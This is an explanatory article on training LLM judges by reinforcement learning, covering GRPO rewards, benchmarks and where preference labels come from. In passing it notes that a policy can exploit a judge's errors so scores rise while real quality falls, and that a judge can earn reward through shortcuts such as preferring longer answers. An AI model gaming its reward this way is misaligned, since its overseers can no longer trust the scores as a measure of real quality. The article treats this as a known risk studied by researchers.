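# Building training data for AI judges trained by reinforcement learning

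## What a reinforcement-learned judge is and what it trains on

An AI judge is a language model that reads a prompt and one or more answers to it, writes out some reasoning, and gives a verdict or a score. Researchers also call it a generative reward model or a reasoning reward model. Since 2025, many groups have trained judges by reinforcement learning. The model compares two answers, one already labeled as better, and earns a reward when its verdict matches the label. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the dominant approach. Besides a base model and an optimizer, it needs only prompts, pairs of answers, and labels.

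The most familiar use of a judge is evaluation. Human grading is slow and costly, so a judge compares two models' answers to many prompts, and the tally ranks the models. A judge can also choose the best of several answers that one model has sampled for the same question, so that the user sees only that one. Training relies on the judge most heavily. The judge supplies the reward for another language model, the policy, whose answers drift toward whatever the judge scores highly. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) lists all of these uses. A known danger of using a judge in training is that the policy can exploit the judge's mistakes, so that its scores keep rising while its quality by a separate standard falls. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) sets out to measure this effect.

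### Judges and scalar reward models

The older tool for the same work is the scalar reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, with no text. It trains on the same kind of pairs. If r(A) and r(B) are the numbers it gives to two answers, the standard Bradley–Terry formula turns them into a probability that A is the better one:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

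Training adjusts the model until the answers labelled as better tend to get higher scores. This takes little compute and often works well, but the model doesn't explain its scores. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three one-sentence answers about Schrödinger's cat. A scalar model gave 4.48 to the correct answer, which said that the cat illustrates superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer false but only lowered the score to 4.47. A longer version of the false answer got 4.66. The extra length seems to have raised the score, but nothing in the output confirms this.

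A judge at least writes out reasoning that people can read. It can also spend more computation on a hard case, by reasoning longer or by voting over several runs. It is more accurate than scalar models in some comparisons but not in others. The 32-billion-parameter judge trained in *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) averaged 81.5% over three benchmarks, against 78.8% for the best scalar model in the paper's table, which had 70 billion parameters. But in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the top entry was a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, which scored 84.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as a judge, scored 79.5%.

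### One training example

A training example for a judge has a prompt, two answers (A and B), and a label that names one of them. The judge receives the prompt and both answers, wrapped in a set of instructions. It does not receive the label, which is used only to calculate the reward.

One prompt in Chen and colleagues' case study is "symptoms of sickle-cell disease". Answer A is a bare list of eleven items, including vision loss and painful skin lesions. Answer B opens with a few lines about the disease, explains seven symptoms, and advises seeing a healthcare provider. B is the correct choice in the study. A judge trained without worked examples of good reasoning chose A because the list was comprehensive and well organized. The full RM-R1 judge gave accuracy a weight of 40%, listed problems with some of A's items, and chose B.

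In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) instruct the judge to state its criteria, compare the two answers in detail, write a reference answer where that helps, and ignore the answers' length and order. Chen and colleagues instruct the judge to first classify the prompt as "chat" or "reasoning". For a reasoning prompt, it solves the problem itself before checking which answers are right; for a chat prompt, it writes a weighted list of criteria. Both groups require the judge to end with its verdict in a fixed format, so that a few lines of code can extract it.

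The exact wording of the prompt seems to matter less than one might expect. Whitehouse and colleagues tried a second prompt that had the judge make a plan and then follow it, and their 8-billion-parameter judge stayed within 2.3 points of its earlier score on each of six test sets.

### One training step

Most of these judges learn by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on math problems. GRPO runs the model several times on the same example and rewards each run relative to the others.

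Suppose the judge gets the same pair eight times. Sampling is random, so the eight runs, called rollouts, contain different reasoning and may end in different verdicts. Say the label is A, and six rollouts end in A and two in B. The verdict reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so the rewards are six ones and two zeros. Their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.433. Each rollout then gets an advantage:

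advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A rollout that matches the label gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 ≈ +0.58, and one that misses gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 ≈ −1.73. The optimizer makes every token in a rollout somewhat more likely if the rollout's advantage is positive, and somewhat less likely if it is negative. To prevent abrupt changes to the model, training caps how much the update can gain from changing any one token's probability, and usually adds a penalty for drifting away from the model as it was before training.

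The size of the push depends on how the group splits:

| Rollouts matching the label, out of 8 | Advantage of a match | Advantage of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The rarer outcome always gets the bigger push per rollout, and a group whose rollouts all match or all miss gives no push. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all rollouts are right or nearly all are wrong. Some implementations compute the standard deviation with n − 1 instead of n, which would change the worked figures to +0.54 and −1.62. Whitehouse and colleagues sampled groups of 5 rollouts per prompt, Chen and colleagues 7, and Raychev and colleagues 8.

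The scale of the reward, by contrast, has no effect after normalization. Chen and colleagues used +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, and with six right out of eight this gives the same normalized values of +0.58 and −1.73. Raychev and colleagues noticed that normalization also cancelled a bonus in their setup that doubled the reward of every correct rollout in some groups. In the J1 paper, Whitehouse and colleagues report that adding a negative reward for wrong verdicts lowered their 8-billion-parameter judge's score by 2.6 points on one benchmark and 6.3 on another, and raised it by 2.9 on a third. If their normalization was the standard one, that change should have done almost nothing, and the differences may be mostly noise between training runs. For that reason, gaps of a few points between judge recipes deserve some suspicion.

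### Why the labels matter so much

The reward depends only on whether the judge's letter matches the label's, so nothing in this procedure measures whether an answer is good. Suppose the label in the worked example is wrong, and the file says B when A is the better answer. The six rollouts that correctly chose A now get −0.58 each, and the two that chose B get +1.73. The optimizer cannot detect the error, so it discourages the reasoning in the six correct rollouts, which may be sound, and reinforces the reasoning in the two that reached the wrong conclusion.

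Correct labels can also reinforce flawed reasoning, because the reward does not depend on how the judge reached its verdict. If the longer answer is better in 80% of the pairs, a judge that always votes for the longer answer earns 80% of the available reward without considering the content. Hong and colleagues attribute the underlying problem to credit assignment, since every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, including the tokens where the judge picks its criteria, so training shapes that choice only indirectly. *R-Align* (2026) similarly objects that a judge can earn the reward with a lucky guess and a flawed analysis, and proposes withholding the reward unless a second model approves the reasoning. The sickle-cell case may be a mild instance. The RM-R1 judge chose B partly because vision loss is "not typical" of the disease, yet sickle-cell disease can damage the retina. The judge's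 verdict matched the label, so the verdict reward would have been the same if this reason had been accurate.

Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning* that data is the largest factor in whether this kind of training succeeds, even though the algorithms get most of the attention. Data matters even more for judges, because the labels define the skill the judge learns. For example, *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a judge of research ideas with the same algorithm and binary reward, using pairs of ideas labelled by which had more impact.

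A judge's accuracy always means agreement with a particular set of labels. Raychev and colleagues started from pairs of stories posted on Reddit and counted the story with more votes as the better one. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on those pairs, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. That model then relabelled other story pairs, and smaller judges trained on its labels. GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the larger model from 60.0% to 83.2%. This doesn't directly measure agreement with the Reddit voters, who weren't asked to compare the two stories side by side.

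### Pairs, single answers and lists

The examples so far are pairwise, meaning the judge compares two answers and picks the better one. This format suits the available data, since people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score either one out of ten. But the judge can pick a different answer when the order of the two is swapped.

A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time, so the order of answers cannot affect its scores. Absolute scores to train on are scarce, but Whitehouse and colleagues train the judge on pairs of chosen and rejected answers instead. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 10 without seeing the other. The reward depends only on which answer scores higher, so no one has to define what a particular score means. If the chosen answer gets 7.5 and the rejected one 6.0, the reward is 1; if the scores are reversed, it is 0.

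They trained pairwise and pointwise judges with 8 billion parameters on the same 22,000 pairs. On questions with checkable answers, the pairwise judge picked the right answer in both orders 39.1% of the time, while the pointwise judge scored the right answer higher 53.8% of the time. That test is harder for pairwise judges because they must be right in both orders. On a wider benchmark that showed each pair in only one order, the pairwise judge led by 59.8% to 54.5%, and at 70 billion parameters by 69.6% to 57.8%. Ties seem to explain a good part of that lead, because the pointwise judges often gave both answers the same score. Averaging 32 sampled scores per answer raised the larger pointwise judge to 70.0%, about level with the 70.4% that the larger pairwise judge reached by voting over 32 runs.

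Another kind of pointwise judge takes a single criterion and decides whether the answer meets it. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prefers this form because a bare comparison merges all the criteria into one and doesn't show which parts of an answer were wrong. In listwise examples, the judge picks the best of more than two answers. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains judges on a mix of all three formats, with about 26,000 examples in total.

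### The benchmarks

A handful of test sets recur in this research. Most report the share of cases in which the judge prefers the right answer.

- *RewardBench* (2024) has about 3,000 prompts with one better and one worse answer each, covering chat, reasoning and safety. Guessing scores 50%, and strong judges now score above 90%.
- RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them the judge must find the one right answer among four, so guessing scores 25%.
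- RM-Bench covers chat, code, math and safety with subtle errors, and varies length and formatting so that in its "hard" comparisons the wrong answer has the more attractive style.
- PPE Preference, half of a benchmark by Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, consists of 16,038 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models.
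- PPE Correctness, the other half, takes questions from five existing tests of knowledge, math, science, coding and instruction following, and labels each sampled answer right or wrong by the test's own check.
- JudgeBench, by Tan and colleagues, has 350 hard pairs in which one model wrote both the right and the wrong answer. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as a failure, so independent coin flips would score 25%.

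These scores measure judging on a fixed set of answers, but a judge that rewards a policy has to score answers that change as the policy learns. Frick and colleagues found that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results in training. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, reasoning judges trained by GRPO were more accurate at every size than judges trained by imitation to output only a verdict, yet the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The referee in those comparisons was also a verdict-only model trained by imitation, which may have biased the result.

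### Where labels come from

Every label in these training sets comes from people, a check, or another model. People vote on, rate, or compare answers, as the Reddit readers and Chatbot Arena users did. A check compares an answer with a known solution or runs a program against its tests. A model can label existing pairs, as Raychev and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model did, or produce an answer designed to be worse, so the label is known in advance.

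Many training sets mix these sources. J1 trains on 22,000 pairs of answers, and no human compared the answers in any pair. In 5,000 of the pairs, the prompt is a math problem and the rejected answer fails to reach the known solution. For the other 17,000, a model slightly rewrites a real user prompt and answers the altered version, and that answer becomes the rejected one.

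## Human preference datasets

A human preference label records which of two answers a person judged better after reading the prompt and both answers. To interpret the label, one also needs to know who the person was, what instruction they followed and what scale they used. Most careful datasets merge several people's verdicts on each pair into one label. The Reddit votes that Raychev and colleagues started from are not preference labels in this sense.

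Many labels that are treated as human don't meet the definition. Sometimes people rated each answer separately and a script later turned the ratings into pairs, which is close enough for most purposes. Sometimes a rule picks the winner from tags, for example by preferring a refusal whenever the prompt is harmful. In a great many pairs, a model picks the winner, and the dataset is considered human only because people labelled a small portion of it. A judge trained on the model's labels learns to predict that model's choices.

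### How people labelled the main sets

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used about 1,000 annotators in the United States, hired through the data company Scale AI. They rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, instead of choosing between answers. They rated the two answers to a prompt one after the other to keep the scores comparable, and at least three people rated each answer. The guidelines and screening came mostly from an earlier dataset, *HelpSteer* (2023), whose roughly 200 annotators took a training course that ended in a test on 35 sample answers.

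The finished set has 10,681 prompts with two answers each. More than 95% of the prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations. People wrote 5.9% of the answers, and models wrote the rest. Wang and colleagues removed prompts that contained code or weren't in English, because their annotators weren't qualified to judge them.

Users of the dataset turn these ratings into preference pairs by comparing the two helpfulness scores and dropping ties. The other four ratings suggest what the annotators meant by "helpful". Helpfulness correlated at 0.94 with correctness and at only 0.06 with verbosity, so the annotators don't seem to have rewarded length for its own sake. The correlation with correctness may be partly a halo effect, since the same person gave both ratings. The group later also collected direct comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference, a set of 9,125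 pairs.

The largest of these sets, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has 40,476 pairs: 18,638 on general topics, 8,857 on code, 8,063 in 13 languages other than English, and 4,918 on science, technology, engineering and math (STEM). Seventeen models generated the answers. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions compared them, with three to five people on each pair. Annotators of STEM pairs needed a relevant degree, and annotators of code pairs needed work experience in software. Each annotator chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marked both answers as invalid, and then justified the choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but could not use language models.

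The code pairs show how much the instructions to annotators matter. Wang and colleagues told the annotators of these pairs to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A scalar reward model trained only on the code pairs then scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, where guessing gets 50%. A model trained only on the science pairs scored 66.7% on the same questions. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the benchmark rewards only correct code, while their annotators also rewarded readable code. If so, the low score reflects different criteria rather than faulty labels.

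Annotators can interpret the same rating scale differently. Scale AI managed the general, science and code pairs, and its annotators mostly rated one answer "better". Translated managed the pairs in other languages, and its annotators' ratings clustered around "slightly better". The companies may have trained their annotators differently, or the prompts in other languages may have been easier, so that the answers differed less. A verdict reward ignores this difference in ratings because it uses only which answer the annotator preferred.

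In Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and then votes for one, calls a tie, or marks both as bad. Visitors get no training or guidelines, and only one person votes on each pair. But unlike hired annotators, visitors wrote the prompt themselves and so know what they wanted. Two public releases contain about 55,000 and 100,000 of these comparisons.

Safety datasets need more carefully defined preference labels, because the safest answer is often not the most helpful one. PKU-SafeRLHF therefore labels separately which answer is more helpful and which is safer. Anyone who trains a judge on it has to reward agreement with one of these labels or find a way to combine them.

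### What is in Skywork-80K

The set that recurs most often in recipes for judges is Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, assembled it from public sources to train scalar reward models, and they list who or what labelled each part:

| Source | Pairs | Listed annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3.1) | 29,682 | ArmoRM, a reward model |
| Magpie Ultra | 27,785 | ArmoRM |
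| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | Human |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | Human |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3) | 2,030 | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Air | 42 | ArmoRM |

The four Magpie sources add up to 59,539 of the 81,973 pairs, or 73%. Language models produced all of these pairs without human involvement. When a language model receives only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, it generates a message, which it can then answer. Magpie collected five answers to each generated prompt and scored them with ArmoRM. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one.

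Liu and colleagues then used ArmoRM's scores again to decide which pairs to keep. They ranked the pairs by the average score of the two answers and kept the top 30% of the math and code pairs and the top 10% of everything else. They noticed that ArmoRM often rated answers from an 8-billion-parameter model above answers from 70-billion-parameter models. They suspected a bias in ArmoRM, so they subtracted a small amount from the scores of the weaker models' pairs. This changed which pairs they kept, but the labels still came from ArmoRM.

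About half of the selected Magpie pairs are math problems, which ArmoRM judges poorly. The RM-R1 paper (Chen and colleagues) lists ArmoRM's accuracy on RM-Bench's math pairs as 57.5%, where guessing gets 50%. Its Magpie labels are surely more accurate than that, because RM-Bench uses subtle errors and telling the best of five answers from the worst is easier. ArmoRM is still a weak source of labels for training a judge of math. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that ArmoRM itself learned from a mix called Preference 700K, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rather than people, supplied more than half of the labels.

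The "Human" entry for WildGuardMix also needs a qualification, because nobody compared the two answers in each pair. The source labels prompts as harmful or benign and answers as refusing or complying. The Skywork group built the pairs from these labels by rule, preferring the refusal for harmful prompts and the compliant answer for benign ones. The group kept only the adversarial pairs that an earlier version of their reward model already ranked correctly, because the full adversarial subset had hurt the model's general accuracy more than it helped with safety.

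HelpSteer2, with 9% of the pairs, is the only source whose labels plainly come from people judging the answers for quality. Its share is about the same in the cleaned mix that Chen and colleagues used for RM-R1, at 7,221 of 72,146 pairs, or 10%. They dropped Magpie Ultra, where a stray token revealed the label, and added 8,000 code pairs and 10,000 math pairs. The code pairs come from a model that deliberately put bugs into working programs, and the math pairs contrast individual steps of solutions.

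*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still trained judges on this collection, combined with HelpSteer3 and the same math and code sources, for about 109,000 pairs in all. The researchers had a large Qwen model judge every pair and kept only the pairs where its verdict matched the stored label. They call the stored label "the ground-truth human label", but people did not label most of the Skywork pairs. Where people did label the pairs, this filter removes every case in which they disagreed with Qwen. Some of those labels were surely mistakes, but others must have reflected differences between human taste and a model's.

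### Curation by people and models together

By 2025 the Skywork group had concluded that public preference datasets were the main limit on reward models. For Skywork-Reward-V2 they gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and tried to make a limited amount of human judgment cover all of them. Over 99% of the pairs contain model-written text, and most of the labels were also synthetic.

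The first stage covered fewer than a million pairs, in eight rounds. It began with Skywork-80K itself. Language models tagged each pair with its type of task, how objective the choice was, how controversial it was, what qualities a good answer should have, and a short guideline for judging that particular pair. Each round then went as follows:

1. Annotators check some of the pairs against the guidelines. They have to use a search engine for factual claims and have a model run any code, but the final decision is theirs. These pairs become the "gold" set.
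2. The group trains a scalar reward model on the "silver" set, which holds the pairs that models have labelled, and tests it on the gold set.
3. For each gold pair, they look at p, the probability that the reward model gives to the human verdict. If p is 0.5 or less, they fetch the eight most similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Otherwise they fetch 8 × (1 − p), rounded up. A gold pair at p = 0.6 brings in four new pairs, and one at p = 0.95 brings in one.
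4. Several language models label the new pairs. Their prompt includes similar pairs from the gold set with the human verdicts, and the group combines the votes. The newly labelled pairs join the silver set, and the next round begins.

The third step focuses labelling on the kinds of pairs the reward model gets wrong. The fourth step gives the language models examples of how people decided similar cases.

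The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs automatically. If the best reward model from the first stage scored the stored chosen answer higher, the pair went through unchanged. If not, language models judged it again, with human-labelled examples in the prompt as before. The group also trained a separate reward model on the human-checked pairs alone. A further filter kept a pair only if its label agreed with this model and with either the language models or the best first-stage model. This left 26 million pairs. Filters like these could preserve any mistake that the reward models share, since a wrong label that both models score as correct passes without being judged again.

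Fewer than 20 human annotators, including some of the paper's authors, produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. Each annotation took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

Liu and colleagues tested what the human work added, using the first round only. They started from a reward model that averaged 71.0 over their benchmarks. Adding pairs that language models had filtered without human examples raised the score by 0.1 points, which could be noise. Adding pairs that people had filtered raised it by 2.3. In another test they varied what the annotators had to work with:

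| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No added pairs (starting model) | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, plus the tags and guidelines | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The three groups of pairs already differed by up to 0.6 points before relabelling, so the first gain is too small to mean much, but the last is large enough to take seriously. People who only read two answers and picked one added about as little as the language models did. Most of the benefit came from people who had guidelines, could look things up and could run the code, and models provided much of that help.

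The final 8-billion-parameter scalar model averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open 70-billion-parameter model in the comparison. In an experiment on an earlier mix of 16 million pairs, about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to outperform the 70-billion-parameter model, while adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting set barely improved performance.

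### Which sets train better models

The same paper has the broadest comparison of public preference sets. Liu and colleagues trained one scalar reward model on each of about 40 sets and ran all of them on the same seven benchmarks. A selection:

| Training set | Source of labels | PPE Preference | RM-Bench | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes, 100k | Site visitors | 69.4 | 58.4 | 61.7 |
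| Arena votes, 55k | Site visitors | 67.1 | 55.6 | 62.5 |
| HelpSteer3 | Hired annotators | 65.5 | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | Hired annotators | 61.5 | 66.3 | 63.6 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 64.4 | 71.8 | 68.8 |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3.1) | ArmoRM | 61.7 | 72.1 | 67.0 |
| All sets combined | Mixed | 65.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 |

Models trained on the two sets of Arena votes have the highest scores in the comparison on PPE Preference, but are among the lowest on RM-Bench. They do well on PPE Preference partly because it also consists of Arena votes, and training on earlier votes taught them what Arena visitors like. RM-Bench tests whether a model can spot a small error in a well-presented answer, which these visitors rarely check for.

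A model trained on data that Anthropic's crowdworkers labelled for harmlessness did far worse, scoring 41.9% on PPE Preference. This is below chance, so the model tended to prefer the answer that Arena visitors rejected. It had probably learned to favor cautious answers, which the crowdworkers were told to choose but most visitors don't want. Even accurate harmlessness labels can be a bad guide to general quality.

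Training on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, gives a slightly higher average score than training on HelpSteer3, which thousands of specialists labeled. But the datasets also differ in size, prompts and the models that wrote the answers, so the comparison can't isolate the value of human labels. It also can't show which dataset is best for training a judge, because it includes only scalar reward models. A scalar model has to learn what it needs from the preference pairs, while a judge can solve the problem itself before choosing an answer.

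Wang and colleagues offer a small test of whether such rankings carry over. They trained both scalar models and judges on four sets of human-labelled pairs, and trained the judges by reinforcement learning:

| Training pairs | RM-Bench, scalar | RM-Bench, judge | JudgeBench, scalar | JudgeBench, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 72.0 |
| HelpSteer3, all | 78.5 | 82.7 | 68.9 | 75.1 |
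| HelpSteer3, English only | 79.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| HelpSteer3, other languages only | 82.4 | 84.2 | 69.4 | 72.3 |

On RM-Bench, the four sets rank in the same order for scalar models and judges, but the gap between best and worst shrinks from 5.1 points for scalar models to 2.5 for judges. On JudgeBench, the full HelpSteer3 set moves from third place for scalar models to first for judges. Its 1.7-point lead over the English set could easily be luck, since JudgeBench has only 350 pairs and the lead amounts to about six of them. The judges also started from a different base model, one already trained to reason, because the group's attempts with the scalar models' base had failed. I conclude only that the choice of set seems to matter less for a judge, and that rankings from scalar models are a rough guide at best.

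### The case for human labels and against them

People can judge qualities that no program can check. Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, which depends on creativity, pace and plot. A model can also label preference pairs, but its labels reflect its own preferences, and GPT-4 is known to favor answers that resemble its own. Wang and colleagues also argued in 2025 that GPT-4's accuracy as an annotator, 86.0% on RewardBench, limited the quality of any dataset it labeled. That argument is weaker now that strong judges score above 90% on the same test. The Skywork group found that unaided models added only 0.1 points, but this result may also become outdated, because cost kept the group from using the strongest reasoning models at scale.

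The usual objection to human labels is their price, but this matters less for judges than for scalar models, which often train on hundreds of thousands of pairs. At that scale, price is a serious obstacle. HelpSteer3 needed at least 120,000 judgments, each with a written reason, and HelpSteer2 discarded about half of its annotations. Chen and colleagues used only 5,000 comparisons in RIGHTDIFF's reinforcement learning stage. With three annotators per pair, at the Skywork group's top price of $0.70 per annotation, labelling that many would cost $10,500. Specialists would charge more, but the total would probably still be small compared with the rest of the project's costs.

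Rushed annotation is harder to fix by spending more. An average HelpSteer3 example has about 6,000 characters of conversation and answers, or roughly 1,000 words, and takes about four minutes to read once. An annotator who decides in ten seconds has not read the whole example. Requiring a written justification or a search slows annotators down but doesn't guarantee attention.

People also miss errors in fluent answers. The scalar model trained on HelpSteer3's English pairs picked the right answer in 84.6% of RM-Bench comparisons when both answers were short, but in only 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer. The model trained on the other languages fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%, so training on human labels doesn't always produce a preference for length. It is unclear whether the preference made the English model less useful. When used as the reward for training a policy, the English model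 raised the policy's score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, from 62.4 to 87.0, while the other model raised it only to 69.8. However, a language model grades that test and may also score long answers higher.

Tools and expertise are a natural way to catch errors hidden by fluent writing, and the Skywork results support using them, but they also change what the human contributes. Liu and colleagues found that models were more reliable than their annotators on math and code, and that models with search tools were faster and usually cheaper on factual questions. Yet when they assigned work to people, they gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs, and they discarded pairs that an annotator couldn't decide. Most of the human effort therefore went to questions with a right answer, where a check or a well-equipped model could have done much of the labeling, and less went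 to subjective pairs, which are the best reason to pay people.

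## Pairs whose better answer can be checked

Answers to some prompts can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion. A math answer can be compared with the known result, a program can be run against its tests, and a few lines of code can check whether a letter uses only capitals. In a checkable pair, the chosen answer passed such a test and the rejected answer failed it. Many public datasets already include answer keys, so labeling takes little more than the computing time to generate the answers.

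### Sampling and pairing

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Take a prompt that has an answer key, a set of tests, or a rule that a program can apply.
2. Sample several answers to it from one or more policies.
3. Check each answer.
4. Pair a right answer with a wrong one. If the answers are all right or all wrong, drop the prompt or sample more.

The last step can waste most of the prompts. Suppose a policy's pass rate on a prompt is p, and it gives n independent answers. They are all right with probability pⁿ and all wrong with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of a usable pair is

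1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With four answers and p = 0.3, the chance of getting at least one right answer and one wrong answer is 1 − 0.008 − 0.240, or about 75%. With p = 0.95 it is about 19%, because the policy usually gets all four right.

| Policy's pass rate | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 94% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 99% | over 99% |
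| 0.8 | 59% | 83% | 97% |

The best policy to sample from therefore solves the problem about half the time. A very strong policy yields as few usable prompts as a very weak one, unless it gets harder problems. Sampling more answers per prompt also helps, but at a pass rate of 0.95, four times as many answers produce only three times as many usable prompts.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and using an average pass rate across prompts can badly overstate the yield. *JURIST* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small judge to choose among candidate programs and tested it on 131 programming problems, with four programs for each from the model DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale. On average 76% of the programs passed, and for p = 0.76 the formula gives a yield of 66%. But all four programs passed on 63.4% of the problems and all four failed on another 13%, so only 24% had both a passing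 and a failing program. The model solved most problems every time and a few never, so not many had a pass rate near the average.

Mixing policies raises the yield of usable pairs. For example, if one policy is right 95% of the time and another 30% of the time, sampling two answers from each gives a usable pair in 92% of cases, a higher rate than sampling four answers from either policy alone. But the right answer will usually come from the stronger policy, so a judge could earn its reward by recognizing that policy's style.

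In *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) paired answers from different models to get more variety. Their dataset, UltraInteract, has about 220,000 pairs from math, coding and logic problems. They threw out code that failed Python's syntax check, so that a judge couldn't find the wrong answer by spotting a syntax error. When 20 attempts at a problem produced no right answer, they tried more expensive models, up to GPT-4 Turbo. If that failed, they showed the model the known solution and had it write an answer from that. This keeps the hardest problems in the dataset, but in those pairs only the chosen answer comes from a model that had seen the solution.

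### Four recipes

Guo, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Reasoning Model*, made some 420,000 pairs, of which about 180,000 are checkable. The questions for the checkable pairs come from four public sets with answer keys: Big-Math, DAPO-Math, Skywork-OR1 and WebInstruct-verified. Two small models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, answered each question several times. Both were trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, so they write out long reasoning before the final solution. Guo and colleagues removed this reasoning from the answers.

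It is hard to tell how much these pairs helped. They made up one-eighth of the training mix for the 32-billion-parameter judge and none for the 7-billion one. Yet the smaller judge picked the right answer in 88.0% of the math pairs in PPE Correctness, compared with 94.3% for the larger. The smaller judge started from a model that was already good at math, and a judge that can solve the problem itself mostly has to compare the two answers with its own. Guo and colleagues trained another model from the same starting point to give a verdict without reasoning, and it did much worse on such problems. It scored 79.5% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, compared with 90.0% for the judge that reasoned.

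TIR-Judge, the judge in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, can write and run Python code before it gives a verdict. For its checkable data, Xu, Chen and colleagues took two answers per prompt from each of four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They kept about 7,500 examples from math, 3,600 from general reasoning and 3,300 from instruction following, together 55% of the training set. The program math-verify compared each math or reasoning result with the answer key. For instruction following, a program checked whether the answers met requirements about wording or structure.

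The true share of checkable data is higher, at 70%, because it should include 4,000 more examples from UltraInteract. Xu and colleagues list these among their human-labelled pairs, but Yuan and colleagues labelled them by comparing answers with known solutions.

One test example asks for a letter in capitals with at least 40 O's. An untrained 8-billion-parameter model tried to count by reading, found 23 in one answer and 20 in the other, and chose an answer that contained lowercase text. TIR-Judge wrote a short program that counted 58 and 60 and also detected the lowercase text. Training on such checks seems to carry over to instructions that no program can check. On IFBench, which has many of these, training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score with the Python tool from 52.5% to 68.9%. Part of that gain only makes up for clumsy use of the tool, since the untrained model scored 61.3%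 without it.

J1's 5,000 checkable pairs come from MATH, a set of competition problems. Whitehouse and colleagues put each pair into the same training batch twice, once in each order, because the right answer should win in either position. Their 8-billion-parameter judge got 42.0% of JudgeBench pairs right in both orders, compared with 36.6% when it was trained on one random order. On the larger PPE Correctness benchmark, the gain was under one point, but rewarding the judge only when both verdicts were right raised the share from 38.3% to 43.9%.

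The 70-billion-parameter J1 judge improved most on math, the subject of its checkable training pairs. Its accuracy on PPE's math pairs, which come from the same dataset as those training pairs, rose from 73.1% to 86.0%. Its accuracy also rose from 59.6% to 66.0% on code and from 61.2% to 65.9% on hard science questions. Some of this improvement may come from the 17,000 chat pairs that were also in its training set.

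Duo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeRLVR*, label single solutions instead of pairs. They sampled 16 solutions to each of 113,000 math problems, eight from each of two models. The judge reads one solution, without the thinking that produced it, and decides whether it is right. For each problem they kept equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a judge that calls everything right earns only half the reward.

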